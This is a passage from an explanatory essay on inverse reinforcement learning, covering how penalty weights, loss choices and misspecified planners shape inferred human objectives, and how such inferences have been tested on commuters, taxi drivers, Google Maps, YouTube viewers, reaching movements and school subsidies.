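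An analyst can also be wrong about which options the person considered, as with the commuter who had never heard of the fast route. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), Freedman and colleagues showed in 2020 that this error can be catastrophic.

Much recent work tries to replace the standard planners with more realistic ones. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) allows for the limits of people's attention, and *More Than Irrational* (2025) attributes some irrational behaviour to imperfect memory. The memory model still assumes that both the person and the analyst know how the environment works. Skalse and Abate's theorems show that even a slight error in some assumptions, including this one, removes any guarantee. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out another common assumption,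 that the person's policy stays the same over time, which is false of anyone still learning.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested how much one such change matters for real people. They used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated motorway. Standard adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) assumes that people plan indefinitely far ahead. Kim and colleagues instead trained several policies on one shared reward function, each giving direct weight only to rewards within a certain number of steps, and let the mixture of policies vary with the situation.

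| Share of actions predicted correctly, in episodes not used for training | Road crossing | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Variable foresight | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copying the behaviour directly | 68.9% | 79.4% |

The new planner predicted behaviour much better than the standard one, but the inferred rewards changed less than we might expect. The rewards from the two methods had an average correlation of about 0.75 for the road crossing and 0.86 for the motorway. When Kim and colleagues retrained the same method from a different random start, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.85 for the road crossing and 0.83 to 0.88 for the motorway. Changing the assumption about foresight therefore altered the inferred rewards only slightly more than retraining did for the road crossing, and no more than retraining did for the motorway.

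The two methods could still share an error. They use the same recordings and the same discount factor, and the participants may have cared about more than their score in the game.

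## How do the weights on combined losses decide the answer?

Many estimation methods minimise a weighted sum of losses. One loss is the misfit between the predicted and the observed choices. The others are penalties, for instance for a complicated objective, for distance from a prior guess, or for action values that contradict each other. With *M* for the misfit, *D* for a penalty and *w* for its loss weight, the analyst looks for the objective *r* that minimises

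$$M(r)+w\,D(r)$$

All the objectives in the identified set have the same misfit, so the penalty alone chooses between them, however small its weight.

### A tiny weight is enough

To prove this, let *m* be the smallest possible misfit, so that the identified set contains every objective with *M*(*r*) = *m*. Choose any member of the set and call it *r*₀. Then take a penalty *D* that is zero at *r*₀ and positive everywhere else, such as the squared distance from *r*₀. For every other objective *r* and every positive weight *w*,

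$$M(r)+w\,D(r)\;>\;m\;=\;M(r_0)+w\,D(r_0)$$

so the method returns *r*₀. If we had centred the penalty on a different member of the set, the same argument would show that the method returns that one instead. The fit is equally good both times, so we can't use it to tell which centre was right.

In our first example, two choices by a commuter who never makes mistakes showed that a minute was worth between 10p and 20p. Even with a weight of one in a million, a penalty on the squared distance from 12p makes the answer 12p, and one centred on 18p makes it 18p.

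If the prior guess lies outside the identified set, the method returns the member of the set closest to the guess when the weight is small. Suppose we guess 30p, and the misfit is 0 for values that fit both choices and 1 for values that don't. With *v* in pounds, the penalty *w*(*v* − 0.3)² is 0.01*w* at 20p, the closest value that fits, so the method returns 20p for any weight below 100. Above 100, it returns 30p, even though 30p doesn't fit both choices.

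### One slow trip and a prior guess

With the softmax model, the weight has a more gradual effect. Suppose we have seen the commuter take the slow route once, when it was £2 cheaper and 10 minutes slower, and a study of other commuters suggests that a minute is worth 30p. We fix the weight on a pound at −1 and the noise scale σ at £1. The misfit is minus the logarithm of the probability of a slow trip, so we minimise

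$$\log\big(1+e^{10v-2}\big)+w\,(v-0.3)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{10}{1+e^{2-10v}}=2w\,(0.3-v)$$

The left side measures how strongly the trip pulls the estimate down, and the right side measures how strongly the penalty pulls it up towards 30p. At 10p, for example, the left side is 2.69 and the right side is 0.4*w*, so a weight of 6.7 gives an estimate of 10p.

| Weight on the penalty | Value of a minute | Value of an hour | Predicted chance of a slow trip |
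|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0p | £0 | 88% |
| 6.7 | 10p | £6 | 73% |
| 25 | 20p | £12 | 50% |
| 62 | 25p | £15 | 38% |

The trip and the guess are the same in every row, yet an analyst could report almost any value from £0 to £18 an hour by changing a setting that many readers would consider a technical detail.

Removing the penalty doesn't give a neutral answer either. The estimate is negative when the weight is below 2, and it falls without limit as the weight approaches zero. This happens because the more someone enjoys travelling, the more certain they are to take the slow route, so the misfit keeps shrinking.

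The weight is easier to defend if we interpret it as a statement about the commuter. Minimising this sum is the same as finding the most probable value of *v* under a normal prior centred on 30p, with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2w}}$$

A weight of 2 means a standard deviation of 50p, so we would hardly trust the guess. A weight of 62 means a standard deviation of 9p. If the study of other commuters found that their values had a standard deviation of 14p, we would have a reason to choose a weight of 25.

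### When more data helps

If the data identify the answer, the weight matters less as we collect more data. Suppose the commuter takes the slow route on 80% of mornings, which gives an estimate of 6.1p without any penalty.

| Mornings observed | Estimate with a weight of 2 | Estimate with a weight of 62 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7p | 15.2p |
| 100 | 6.2p | 7.8p |
| 1,000 | 6.1p | 6.3p |

If we add up the misfit over the mornings, it grows with each morning while the penalty stays the same size, so the penalty's influence shrinks. If we average the misfit instead, as a lot of software does, the penalty keeps its influence however many mornings we observe. A weight of 2 would then give 10.5p, and a weight of 62 would give 26p.

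We can also choose this weight by *validation*: setting some data aside and picking the weight whose estimate best predicts that data. If we estimated *v* from the single slow trip and checked the estimates against a long record in which 80% of trips were slow, we would choose a weight of about 4.2, which gives an estimate of 6.1p.

### When more data doesn't help

Now suppose the commuter has to stand for all ten extra minutes on the slow route. Each extra minute then costs them an amount *a* for the delay and an amount *b* for the discomfort. Since the delay and discomfort always occur together, we can learn only the sum *a* + *b*, which we will assume is £0.20.

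We could choose between the possible splits by minimising a penalty on both amounts:

$$w_1a^2+w_2b^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad a+b=0.2$$

Substituting *b* = 0.2 − *a* and setting the derivative to zero gives *w*₁*a* = *w*₂*b*, and therefore

$$a=0.2\,\frac{w_2}{w_1+w_2}$$

With equal weights, delay and discomfort cost 10p each. If the weight on delay is three times the weight on discomfort, delay costs 5p and discomfort 15p. If the weights are swapped, delay costs 15p and discomfort 5p. Dividing both weights by a million doesn't change the costs, because the formula uses only the ratio of the weights.

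The same is true if we estimate the sum from the record. The misfit depends only on *a* + *b*, so its derivatives with respect to *a* and *b* are equal, and at the minimum *w*₁*a* must still equal *w*₂*b*. Recording more mornings brings the estimated sum closer to 20p but never changes the ratio of *a* to *b*.

This would matter if the city were deciding whether to add seats. Seats for the ten extra minutes would be worth £1 a trip to the commuter with equal weights, but 50p or £1.50 with the unequal ones. We can't use validation to find out which figure is right, because every split with the same sum predicts the same choices on the mornings we set aside and so gets the same score. Validation would help only if delay and discomfort occurred separately on some of those mornings.

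However, changing the weights can't produce every answer that fits the behaviour. A commuter who dislikes delay by 30p a minute and likes standing by 10p would behave the same way, but no pair of positive weights gives this answer, because the commuter always comes out disliking both. To get it, we would have to change the penalty itself, for instance by centring it on those values.

If we penalised the absolute amounts, *w*₁|*a*| + *w*₂|*b*|, instead of their squares, the whole 20p would go to whichever amount had the smaller weight. With weights of 1.00 and 1.01, the commuter would seem to care only about delay and, with the weights swapped, only about discomfort.

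### Penalties on the size of the rewards

Ng and Russell's linear programme includes a penalty of λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values. According to The Gradient, this penalty encourages rewards that are non-zero in only a few states.

The student who always goes to the café instead of the library shows how much depends on it. With a small λ, the programme returned +1 for the café and −1 for the library. Suppose we use a separate penalty for each place, with a weight of 1 for the café and 3 for the library. The programme now maximises

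$$2R_{\text{café}}-2R_{\text{library}}-|R_{\text{café}}|-3\,|R_{\text{library}}|$$

with each reward still between −1 and 1. The solution is +1 for the café and 0 for the library, so the student seems to like the café and have no feelings about the library. If we swap the weights, we get 0 for the café and −1 for the library, and the student seems to be avoiding the library. The record is the same in all three cases.

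This penalty corresponds to the Laplacian prior mentioned earlier, whose density is proportional to exp(−λ|*R*|). Using equal weights, as in the original programme, therefore means assuming beforehand that the student's rewards for the café and the library are equally likely to be large. This is a reasonable default if we know nothing about either.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) return to a convex version of the problem because most later methods are not convex, which makes it harder to get robust and reproducible results. A solver for a convex problem can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best, so two analysts who use the same λ can expect equally good solutions, although both could have chosen the wrong λ.

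### The weight on entropy

In GAIL, the adversarial method that matches visiting frequencies, the imitator gets a bonus of λ times the entropy of its policy. Rawat and Rust note that with an optimal discriminator, the matching part of the objective measures the distance between the imitator's visiting frequencies and the demonstrator's. The weight λ therefore sets how much accuracy the imitator gives up to be less predictable.

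For the commuter's one-off choice, we can solve the problem exactly. If *q* is the imitator's probability of taking the slow route and the commuter's is 0.8, the solution satisfies

$$(1+\lambda)\log\frac{q}{1-q}=\log\frac{0.8+q}{1.2-q}$$

With λ at zero, *q* is 80%, so the imitator copies the commuter perfectly. With λ at 0.1, it takes the slow route only 76% of the time, and with λ at 1, only 61%. These figures assume unlimited data. Both parts of the objective are averages, so the bonus doesn't lose its influence as the record grows. Anyone can see this error by comparing the imitator's choices with the commuter's, which isn't true of the split between delay and discomfort.

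When we infer a reward using maximum causal entropy, the weight on entropy is the noise scale σ. In the earlier commuter example, halving σ raised the inferred value of a minute from 6p to 13p without changing the fit.

Even the kind of entropy is a choice. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the approach from the usual Shannon entropy to a wider class of penalties on the policy, all of which rule out the explanation that every reward is equal. Suppose we replace the entropy bonus with a penalty of half the sum of the squared probabilities. A person then maximises

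$$\sum_a q(a)\,Q(a)-\tfrac12\sum_a q(a)^2$$

As long as a person sometimes takes each route, the difference in value between the routes equals the difference between the probabilities of taking them. For our commuter, that is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the slow route is 60p better and a minute is worth 14p.

### Penalties for inconsistency

Some penalties don't express a guess about what the person wants. They measure whether the estimated values obey the equations of the model. Luo and Sang (2022), in *Penalized Sieve Estimation of Structural Models*, maximise

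$$\text{log-likelihood}\;-\;\omega\times\text{violation of the model's equations}$$

This saves them from solving the model again for every candidate objective. Rawat and Rust describe a version for Markov decision processes, called SEES, in which the violation is the average squared error in the soft Bellman equation.

The penalty prevents the method from explaining purchases of the weekly bus pass by overvaluing the savings. At a daily discount factor of 0.9, the pass costs £20 and saves £20.48. If a commuter buys it on 90% of Mondays and σ is £1, buying must be worth £2.20 more than not buying. If ω were zero, the method could fit the purchases by valuing the savings at £22.20, although the discounted fares add up to less. With a large ω, it must use the correct £20.48, so the reward must include another £1.72 for something else, such as the convenience of carrying a pass.

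Larger values of ω are therefore better, which is not true of λ in Ng and Russell's programme. Luo and Sang start with a moderate value and repeatedly multiply it by ten until the estimates settle, which in their simulations means that two successive 95% confidence intervals overlap by at least 95% of their length. They tested the method on a simulated firm that sets its own price, with a true parameter of 1. Over 1,000 simulated data sets, their estimates averaged 1.005, the same as full maximum likelihood, while a simpler two-step method averaged 0.966.

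The estimate provably approaches the truth if ω, the weight on violations of the model's equations, grows without limit as the data accumulate. But the proof assumes that only one parameter value maximizes the likelihood when those equations hold. If several objectives fit equally well and all satisfy the equations, their violations are all zero, so no value of ω can separate them.

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, also add a likelihood loss to a Bellman error. Their method, GLADIUS, needs no tuned weight. They calculate the Bellman error only for an *anchor action* in each state, whose reward the analyst claims to know. With unlimited data and flexible enough networks, one set of action values brings both losses to their minimum at once. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are those minimum values, then for any positive *w*

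$$M(Q)+w\,B(Q)\;\ge\;m_1+w\,m_2$$

where *M* is the likelihood loss and *B* the Bellman error. The two sides are equal only when both losses are at their minimum, so every positive weight gives the same answer. With a weight of zero, the method just copies the behaviour. In a small sample, the two losses can conflict, and the weight matters again.

The anchor reward now determines the answer instead. In the two rooms, we found two reward functions with identical softmax behaviour. One gives 1 for ending up in room 2 and nothing for room 1. The other gives 10 for moving to room 2, −10 for leaving it, and nothing for staying in either room. GLADIUS should return the first if we assume that ending up in room 1 is worth nothing, and the second if we assume that staying is worth nothing in both rooms. Both losses are at their minimum in each case.

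*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls the anchor "a normalization, not a restriction", whereas Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both descriptions are fair, because the model can still fit any softmax behaviour with the anchor in place, but a false anchor distorts the other inferred rewards, as in the earlier example where researchers wrongly set firms' fixed costs to zero.

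It is also possible to add a penalty by accident. The Bellman error compares an action's value with the average value of the states it might lead to. The record contains only the state that actually followed, so the obvious shortcut is to use that one. Kang and colleagues point out that, on average, the squared error then becomes

$$\text{squared Bellman error}+\beta^2\,\text{Var}\big[V(s')\big]$$

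The extra term penalises uncertain futures, with a weight of β². Suppose a bus is late one day in five, and arriving on time is worth *g* more to the commuter than arriving late. The variance is 0.2 × 0.8 × *g*² = 0.16*g*², so with β at 0.9 the penalty is about 0.13*g*². This penalty pulls the estimate towards a commuter who doesn't mind being late, and more data won't remove it. GLADIUS uses its second network to estimate the term and subtract it.

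### What counts as misfit?

So far we have varied the penalties, but we also choose how to measure misfit. *Inverse optimisation* means finding an objective under which an observed decision is the best solution to a known optimisation problem. When no objective fits all of a person's decisions, the loss we choose determines which decisions the inferred objective gets wrong, and by how much.

One option is the *suboptimality loss*, which measures how much worse the person's decision was than the best one, according to the candidate objective. Another is the *decision loss*, which measures how far the predicted decision is from the one the person made.

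These can give opposite answers. Suppose that on Monday the commuter takes a slow route that is £2 cheaper and 10 minutes slower. On Tuesday, the commuter turns down a slow route that is £3 cheaper and 10 minutes slower. If the commuter never errs, a minute is worth at most 20p according to Monday's choice and at least 30p according to Tuesday's. The total suboptimality loss in pounds is

$$\max(0,\,10v-2)+\max(0,\,3-10v)$$

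The suboptimality loss is £1 for any value from 20p to 30p and more for any other value. The decision loss counts wrong predictions. A value below 20p gets Monday right and Tuesday wrong, a value above 30p does the reverse, and a value in between gets both days wrong. Values between 20p and 30p therefore minimise the suboptimality loss but maximise the decision loss.

The choice between the two losses depends on what kind of mistakes we think the commuter makes. A commuter with a value of 25p would have lost only 50p on each day, so the suboptimality loss makes sense if we think the commuter makes small mistakes. The decision loss makes more sense if we think the commuter usually chooses perfectly but had some unusual reason on one of the two days. The softmax likelihood gives exactly 25p here, because it also assigns higher probability to small mistakes than to large ones.

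Another weakness of the suboptimality loss is that, if we don't fix the weight on a pound, we can make the loss zero by setting every reward to zero. The decision loss can be harder to compute, because it generally requires a new prediction of the decision for each candidate objective. Rawat and Rust describe studies of biological behaviour that do this by solving the whole control problem again at every step of the search.

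If some objective fits all the decisions perfectly, both losses can reach zero, and the choice between them matters much less.

### What people do and what they say

Analysts sometimes combine *revealed preferences*, meaning actual choices, with *stated preferences*, meaning answers to hypothetical questions. They can do this by adding up a loss for each:

$$w_R\,M_R(v)+w_S\,M_S(v)$$

Suppose the commuter takes the slow route on 80% of real mornings, but chooses it only half the time in a questionnaire about the same two routes. With σ at £1, the real choices imply 6.1p a minute and the answers imply 20p. If *M_R* and *M_S* are average losses, minimising their weighted sum gives the value at which the predicted share of fast trips is

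$$\frac{0.2\,w_R+0.5\,w_S}{w_R+w_S}$$

| Share of the weight on the questionnaire | Value of a minute |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.9p |
| 50% | 13.8p |
| 90% | 18.8p |

If we observed more mornings and asked more questions, we could estimate the 80% and the 50% more precisely, but we still wouldn't know which to trust. The commuter might answer carelessly because nothing is at stake, or might think harder about the answers than about a choice made half asleep at the bus stop.

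We could try to estimate the weight from the data by giving the questionnaire its own noise scale, so that noisier answers count for less. This assumes that the same value of *v* lies behind both the choices and the answers. In our example, the best fit would then keep 6.1p and treat the answers as pure noise, because someone who answered at random would also choose the slow route half the time. Asking about several fares would help to distinguish random answers from a real preference. But if the commuter consistently valued a minute at 20p in the questionnaire and 6p on real mornings, estimating the noise would not settle which value to use when planning a bus lane.

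### Using the right weights at the wrong time

Sometimes we do know the weights. Suppose we have inferred from a doctor's decisions that missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The doctor should then act whenever the risk of pneumonia is at least 1%, as in the earlier heart attack example. If we train a system to read chest X-rays for this doctor, it seems natural to penalise missed cases 99 times as heavily as false alarms.

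Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, found that this made the system worse, even when they judged it by the weighted loss itself. They compared it with a system trained on an ordinary, unweighted loss. They then adjusted each predicted risk *q* afterwards to

$$\frac{99\,q}{99\,q+(1-q)}$$

which is the prediction that minimises the weighted loss if *q* is the true risk. A risk of 1% becomes 50%, for example.

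They tested both approaches on chest X-rays and on two standard collections of photographs, giving one class 99 times the weight of any other. The table shows the average weighted loss over five training runs, where lower is better.

| Class with the extra weight | Weights used in training | Predictions adjusted afterwards | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
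| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Infiltration (a shadow on the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cats | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% |
| Maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% |

In every case except infiltration, the worst run with adjusted predictions beat the best run with weighted training. The benefit for the final classifications was smaller: 5.8% for pneumonia, 2.3% for pneumothorax and less than 1% for the photographs. There was no average difference for cardiomegaly or infiltration.

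Autor and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two effects of a loss during training. It determines which prediction is best for a given risk and how much the system gains by estimating that risk more accurately. The 99-to-1 weights correctly set the best prediction for each risk, but they can reduce the gain from estimating the risk more accurately. They push most predictions for pneumonia close to 100%, so learning more about a patient hardly changes the prediction.

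We can check this in a simplified version with only two classes. Suppose a system gives a group of patients a 30% risk of pneumonia, but could learn to split them into two equal groups with risks of 10% and 50%. The split would reduce the unweighted loss by 0.10 per patient. For comparison, we can scale the weighted loss so that the two losses are equal when the only information available is that 0.3% of patients have pneumonia, as in the training data. The same split would then reduce the weighted loss by only 0.011 per patient.

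The doctor would act on a risk of either 10% or 50%, so telling them apart doesn't change the decision. But neural networks learn through many small adjustments, and Autor and colleagues suggest that the weights distort this process. Their model also implies that the weights increase the gain from learning when risks are extreme, so they accept that weighted training might work better on tasks that are very easy to learn. If a system could learn the true risks perfectly, adjusting its predictions afterwards would be enough.

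## What has been inferred about real people, and how was it checked?

Researchers have inferred objectives from the records of a bus-maintenance manager, taxi drivers, YouTube viewers, readers of online fiction and people reaching for a vertical bar. They can't observe these people's reward functions directly, so they have to check their inferences indirectly. They usually test whether the inferred objective predicts choices left out of the estimation. A harder test is to predict what people will do after conditions change. Researchers can also ask people what they want and compare the answers with the inferred objective.

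### A bus depot and a taxi fleet

John Rust's 1987 study examined how Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when each bus needed a new engine. Replacing an engine early wastes money, but waiting risks a breakdown with passengers on board. Rust had ten years of monthly records of mileage and engine replacements for 104 buses.

Let *x* be the mileage since the last replacement, *c*(*x*) the monthly cost of running a bus with that mileage, and *R* the cost of a new engine. Zurcher's rewards are then

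$$r(x,\text{keep})=-c(x),\qquad r(x,\text{replace})=-R-c(0)$$

The running cost includes the goodwill the company loses when a bus breaks down, which doesn't appear in any accounts. Rust assumed a simple formula for *c* and looked for the costs that made Zurcher's decisions most probable under the softmax model.

A version of the model in which Zurcher looked ahead fitted the record better than one in which he considered only the current month. This is evidence of planning only if the formula for *c* is about right, because without a formula, for any discount factor there is some reward function that fits the record. Rust also used the estimates to forecast how many engines Zurcher would buy at other prices. He had no record of Zurcher's decisions at those prices, so he couldn't check the forecast.

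In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues applied their maximum entropy method to satellite-tracking records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They inferred weights for features such as road type, speed and turns, then tested the model on routes they had kept out of the estimation. On average, the predicted route matched 79% of the actual route's length, and only 53% of predictions matched at least nine tenths of it. Predicting that every driver would take the fastest route matched 72% of the length, so inferring the drivers' preferences added about seven percentage points. Rawat and Rust mistakenly treat the 79% as a share of routes, saying that the model predicted nearly 80% of them correctly.

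### What the Google Maps gain measures

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) used 110 million trips to infer a reward function with 360 million parameters, and tested it on 10 million trips from other dates. They report that route quality improved by 16% for cars and 24% for two-wheelers such as mopeds.

"Quality" here means agreement with what people did. A recommended route counts as correct only if it matches the traveller's route exactly. The gain is relative to an earlier method that looked for the fastest route, with penalties that engineers had set by hand for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Barnes and colleagues also measured overlap, the proportion of road segments in either route that appear in both.

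| | Fastest route | With hand-set penalties | With the inferred rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars worldwide, exact match | 38.9% | 42.8% | 49.6% |
| Cars worldwide, overlap | 65.4% | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| Two-wheelers in the test cities, exact match | 45.1% | 44.8% | 55.6% |
| Two-wheelers in the test cities, overlap | 70.5% | 71.5% | 75.9% |

For cars, the 16% gain is a rise of just under seven percentage points in exact matches, and half the drivers still took a different route from the one recommended. Overlap rose by only three points. Exact matching is strict, since one different turn makes the whole route count as wrong, but it also makes the relative gain look large.

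Much of the improvement came from letting every road segment have its own reward. In the nine cities where Barnes and colleagues compared methods, their new algorithm matched 45.5% of car routes exactly when the reward was a weighted sum of features, and 50.3% when it was a neural network plus a separate parameter for each segment. The choice of algorithm mattered less, since with the more flexible reward function the new algorithm was only about 0.4% better than the next best for cars.

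But the segment parameters don't always describe what drivers like. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model gave the gated segment a large positive reward. That reward corrects a mistake in the map, and Barnes and colleagues accept that some of their inferred rewards don't reflect people's true preferences. The trips were also recorded while people were using the app's navigation, so some drivers were presumably following its directions rather than choosing their own routes.

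This would be a problem for a city trying to predict how drivers would respond to a toll, but not for an app that recommends the road past the gate.

### Equally good predictions from different objectives

Testing a model on held-out trips can show that it has left out something important or merely memorised its training data. But the test can't distinguish between objectives that predict the same behaviour, as in the example of the commuter's delay and discomfort.

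Drivers travelling to and from an island with two bridges might care only about time. Or they might also dislike driving onto the island, by an amount equivalent to £3, and enjoy leaving it by the same amount. The second objective differs from the first by a form of potential shaping, so both predict the same route for every trip and would get the same score on any number of held-out trips.

Now the city opens a tunnel to the island. If the £3 feelings are about the bridges, drivers who have them will go out of their way to arrive by tunnel and leave by bridge, while drivers who care only about time will use whichever is quicker. We could learn which objective was right only from trips made after the tunnel opened.

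In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research on travel, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) take accuracy on held-out trips as evidence about prediction for the same population, network and kinds of action as in the data. To judge whether a method has recovered people's preferences, they want evidence from actual interventions, or from simulated data where the true preferences are known. They find that evidence from interventions, and from applying a model to a new network, is still limited.

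In Kim and colleagues' road-crossing experiment, the most accurate predictions came from simply copying people's behaviour, so high accuracy doesn't show that an objective is needed to predict what people do.

### Eighty-three per cent accuracy on YouTube

A score can also be less impressive than it sounds. *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior* (Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak, 2019) studied 140,000 videos published between 2007 and 2015. It treated all the viewers of a category, such as gaming or news, as a single decision maker with limited attention. The state was whether a video had more than 10,000 views after a day. The six possible actions combined few or many comments with negative, neutral or positive ratings.

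Hoiles and colleagues first tested whether any utility function could explain the behaviour of YouTube users, as the study of bail judges did for its subjects. They applied Caplin and Dean's two conditions for costly attention to every pair of video categories. Of the 153 pairs, 45 passed, and these were all the pairs that can be formed from ten of the 18 categories. Those ten categories contained 90% of the videos. The other pairs failed only narrowly. Hoiles and colleagues conclude that most groups of YouTube users behave as if they were maximising a utility function while economising on attention. This conclusion applies to groups rather than individuals, because the combined behaviour of thousands of people can be consistent even if none of them has consistent preferences.

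They then inferred utilities from 80% of the videos, used them to predict behaviour on the rest, and reported 83% accuracy. This figure comes from 18 comparisons, one for popular and one for unpopular videos in each of nine categories. In each, they compared the action with the highest inferred utility with the action that most strongly indicated that level of popularity in the test data. They numbered the actions from 1 to 6 and took the difference between the two actions' numbers.

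The prediction was within two steps of the actual action in 15 of the 18 comparisons (83%). It was exactly right in five (28%), all for popular videos. Two steps is a generous margin on a six-action scale. Even a prediction that is one step away can be wrong about both the comments and the ratings, because action 3 is few comments with positive ratings and action 4 is many comments with negative ratings.

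In 15 of the 18 comparisons, the predictions were also right about whether there would be few or many comments. But we can calculate from the published results that always guessing action 3 would have come within two steps 15 times, and always guessing action 4 would have done so 17 times. Guessing that popular videos get many comments and unpopular ones get few would have been right 16 times. The inferred utilities therefore predicted no better than simple rules with no model of what viewers want.

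### What does an arm movement minimise?

People could move a hand to a target in many ways, but their movements are very regular. Researchers have explained this by assuming that the brain minimises some cost function, but they disagree about which one. When people reach for a fixed point, different cost functions often predict nearly the same path.

Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, designed a task to distinguish between the candidate costs. They asked 20 people to close their eyes and quickly touch a tall vertical bar at any height they liked. Leaving the height open helps because the candidate costs predict different landing points on the bar. Each person made 20 movements from each of five starting positions, for a total of 2,000.

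Berret and colleagues considered eight costs from earlier research, including mechanical energy, the effort of the nerves that drive the muscles, and several measures of jerkiness. For each person, they searched for the weighted sum of these costs whose lowest-cost movements came closest to the person's average movements. For 15 of the 20 people, this sum was essentially a mixture of two costs: the mechanical energy used to move the arm, and the squared acceleration of the joints, which is lower for smoother movements.

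They then simulated every movement with one fixed mixture for everyone and compared the results with those for single costs.

| Assumed cost | Average error in where the finger lands on the bar |
|---|---|
| Joint smoothness | About 5 cm |
| Energy and joint smoothness | About 8 cm |
| Energy | About 11 cm |
| Neural effort | Up to 23 cm |

Smoothness alone best predicted where people touched the bar, but some of its predicted paths curved in the wrong direction. Energy alone predicted the right direction for those paths but too much curvature. The mixture came closest overall because these errors partly cancelled out.

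In the mixture, energy had ten times the weight of acceleration, but the two costs have different units, so energy did not necessarily matter ten times as much. In the individual results, energy made up about 40% of the total cost on average and joint smoothness about 35%.

The evidence for a mixture is weaker than these results suggest. Berret and colleagues chose the mixture and tested it on the same movements, so they did not test whether it predicts new ones. The best mixture also can never fit worse than the best single cost function, by the measure the search minimises, because the search can always set the other weights to zero. The result also depends on how we measure the distance between two movements, which Berret and colleagues describe as an unresolved question, although a second measure led them to the same conclusion.

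Two participants behaved differently from the rest, touching widely scattered points on the bar. For them, the method gave energy no weight and left average errors of more than 6 cm, compared with less than 2 cm for the people it fitted best. Perhaps they had an objective that was not among the eight candidates, such as trying out the whole bar, in which case the method would still have returned a weighted sum of those eight.

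*Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement* (2016), a later experiment on reaching, found no clear advantage for a mixture of costs. The average error was 5.5 cm for a mixture and 6.2 cm for a cost based only on the geometry and timing of the movement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Energy alone was the worst of the single costs, with an error of 15.5 cm, although it had been one of the best in the bar experiment. People may weigh these costs differently in different tasks, in which case the weights from one task are a poor guide to those in another.

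### Tennis players' beliefs

Sometimes we can be fairly sure of the reward, as in the earlier example of a tennis server who wants only to win the game. According to Rawat and Rust, Anderson and colleagues (2025) used this assumption, and restricted the form players' beliefs could take, to infer what professionals believe about the chance of winning after a serve in each direction.

For example, suppose a tennis player serves left and right equally often but wins more often after serving left. If the player cares only about winning, they seem to believe that the two directions are equally good, and we can compare this belief with the results. Anderson and colleagues found that most of the top players they studied could have won more service games by choosing directions differently, and they attribute this to distorted beliefs.

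This check covers the players' beliefs but not the assumed reward, which is winning the current game. A player might also want to save energy or hide a strong serve until later in the match, and an analyst would then mistake these aims for false beliefs. Still, the assumption is much safer for professional tennis than for a commuter's choice of bus.

### Predicting what happens after a change

The best-known success of the harder test comes from rural Mexico. In the late 1990s, the government began paying poor families whose children attended school, starting in randomly chosen villages. In a study published in 2006, Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin estimated parents' preferences using only families who had not received the payments. They then predicted how much attendance would rise in the villages that received the payments, and compared the prediction with what happened.

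They could do this without having seen a subsidy because children's wages varied. Let *a* be the value that a family places on a child being in school, *w* the wage the child could earn instead, and *m* the value of a peso to the family. School is then better than work by *a* − *mw*. A subsidy *s* changes this to

$$a-m(w-s)$$

which is the same as if the wage had fallen by *s*. Families facing lower wages therefore show what families with a subsidy would do. The full model also covers decisions about having children and the effect of schooling on later choices.

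Rawat and Rust describe the prediction as accurate. It could easily have failed, for example if parents had treated government money differently from their children's earnings, so its success supports the assumption that they treat the two alike. But it doesn't single out one objective. A subsidy adds a known amount to the reward for one action, and Kalouptsidi and colleagues proved that all the reward functions that fit the original behaviour predict the same response to changes of that kind. To choose between them, we would need a change for which their predictions differ, like the new tunnel to the island.

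Research on serial fiction is beginning to provide such tests. In *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*, Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) studied 15 months of records from a platform where readers can pay for the next episode or wait until it is free. They used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and included the chapter text in the state. Readers who usually pay and readers who usually wait together accounted for most of the reading and nearly all the purchases.

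Lee and colleagues used the inferred rewards to simulate other ways of charging. In the simulations, free access to some episodes increased later purchases because it helped people who were willing to pay get through weaker parts of the story. The platform also earned more when it charged for the most gripping episodes and left weaker ones free. According to Rawat and Rust, a model that Lee and colleagues estimated from a control group also accurately predicted how a treatment group's behaviour changed in a field experiment. This supports the model for changes like the one in the experiment, but not necessarily for every pricing scheme they simulated.

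In *Pay Now or Wait to Unlock?*, Lee, Kumar and Sudhir used a natural experiment in which a fiction platform shortened the wait for 10,000 series with more than a million users. People read much more. Moderate cuts could increase revenue, but drastic ones could reduce paid reading because people no longer needed to pay to read on soon. This happened less in series with strong cliffhangers. These results are a demanding test for a model of readers' objectives, which would have to reproduce all of them, including the change in direction between moderate and drastic cuts.

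Barnes and colleagues inferred separate driving rewards for different regions, and these were less accurate when applied to other regions. They interpret this as a sign of local preferences, but it could also be because the rewards reflected local circumstances missing from the map data, such as the gate in Nottingham.

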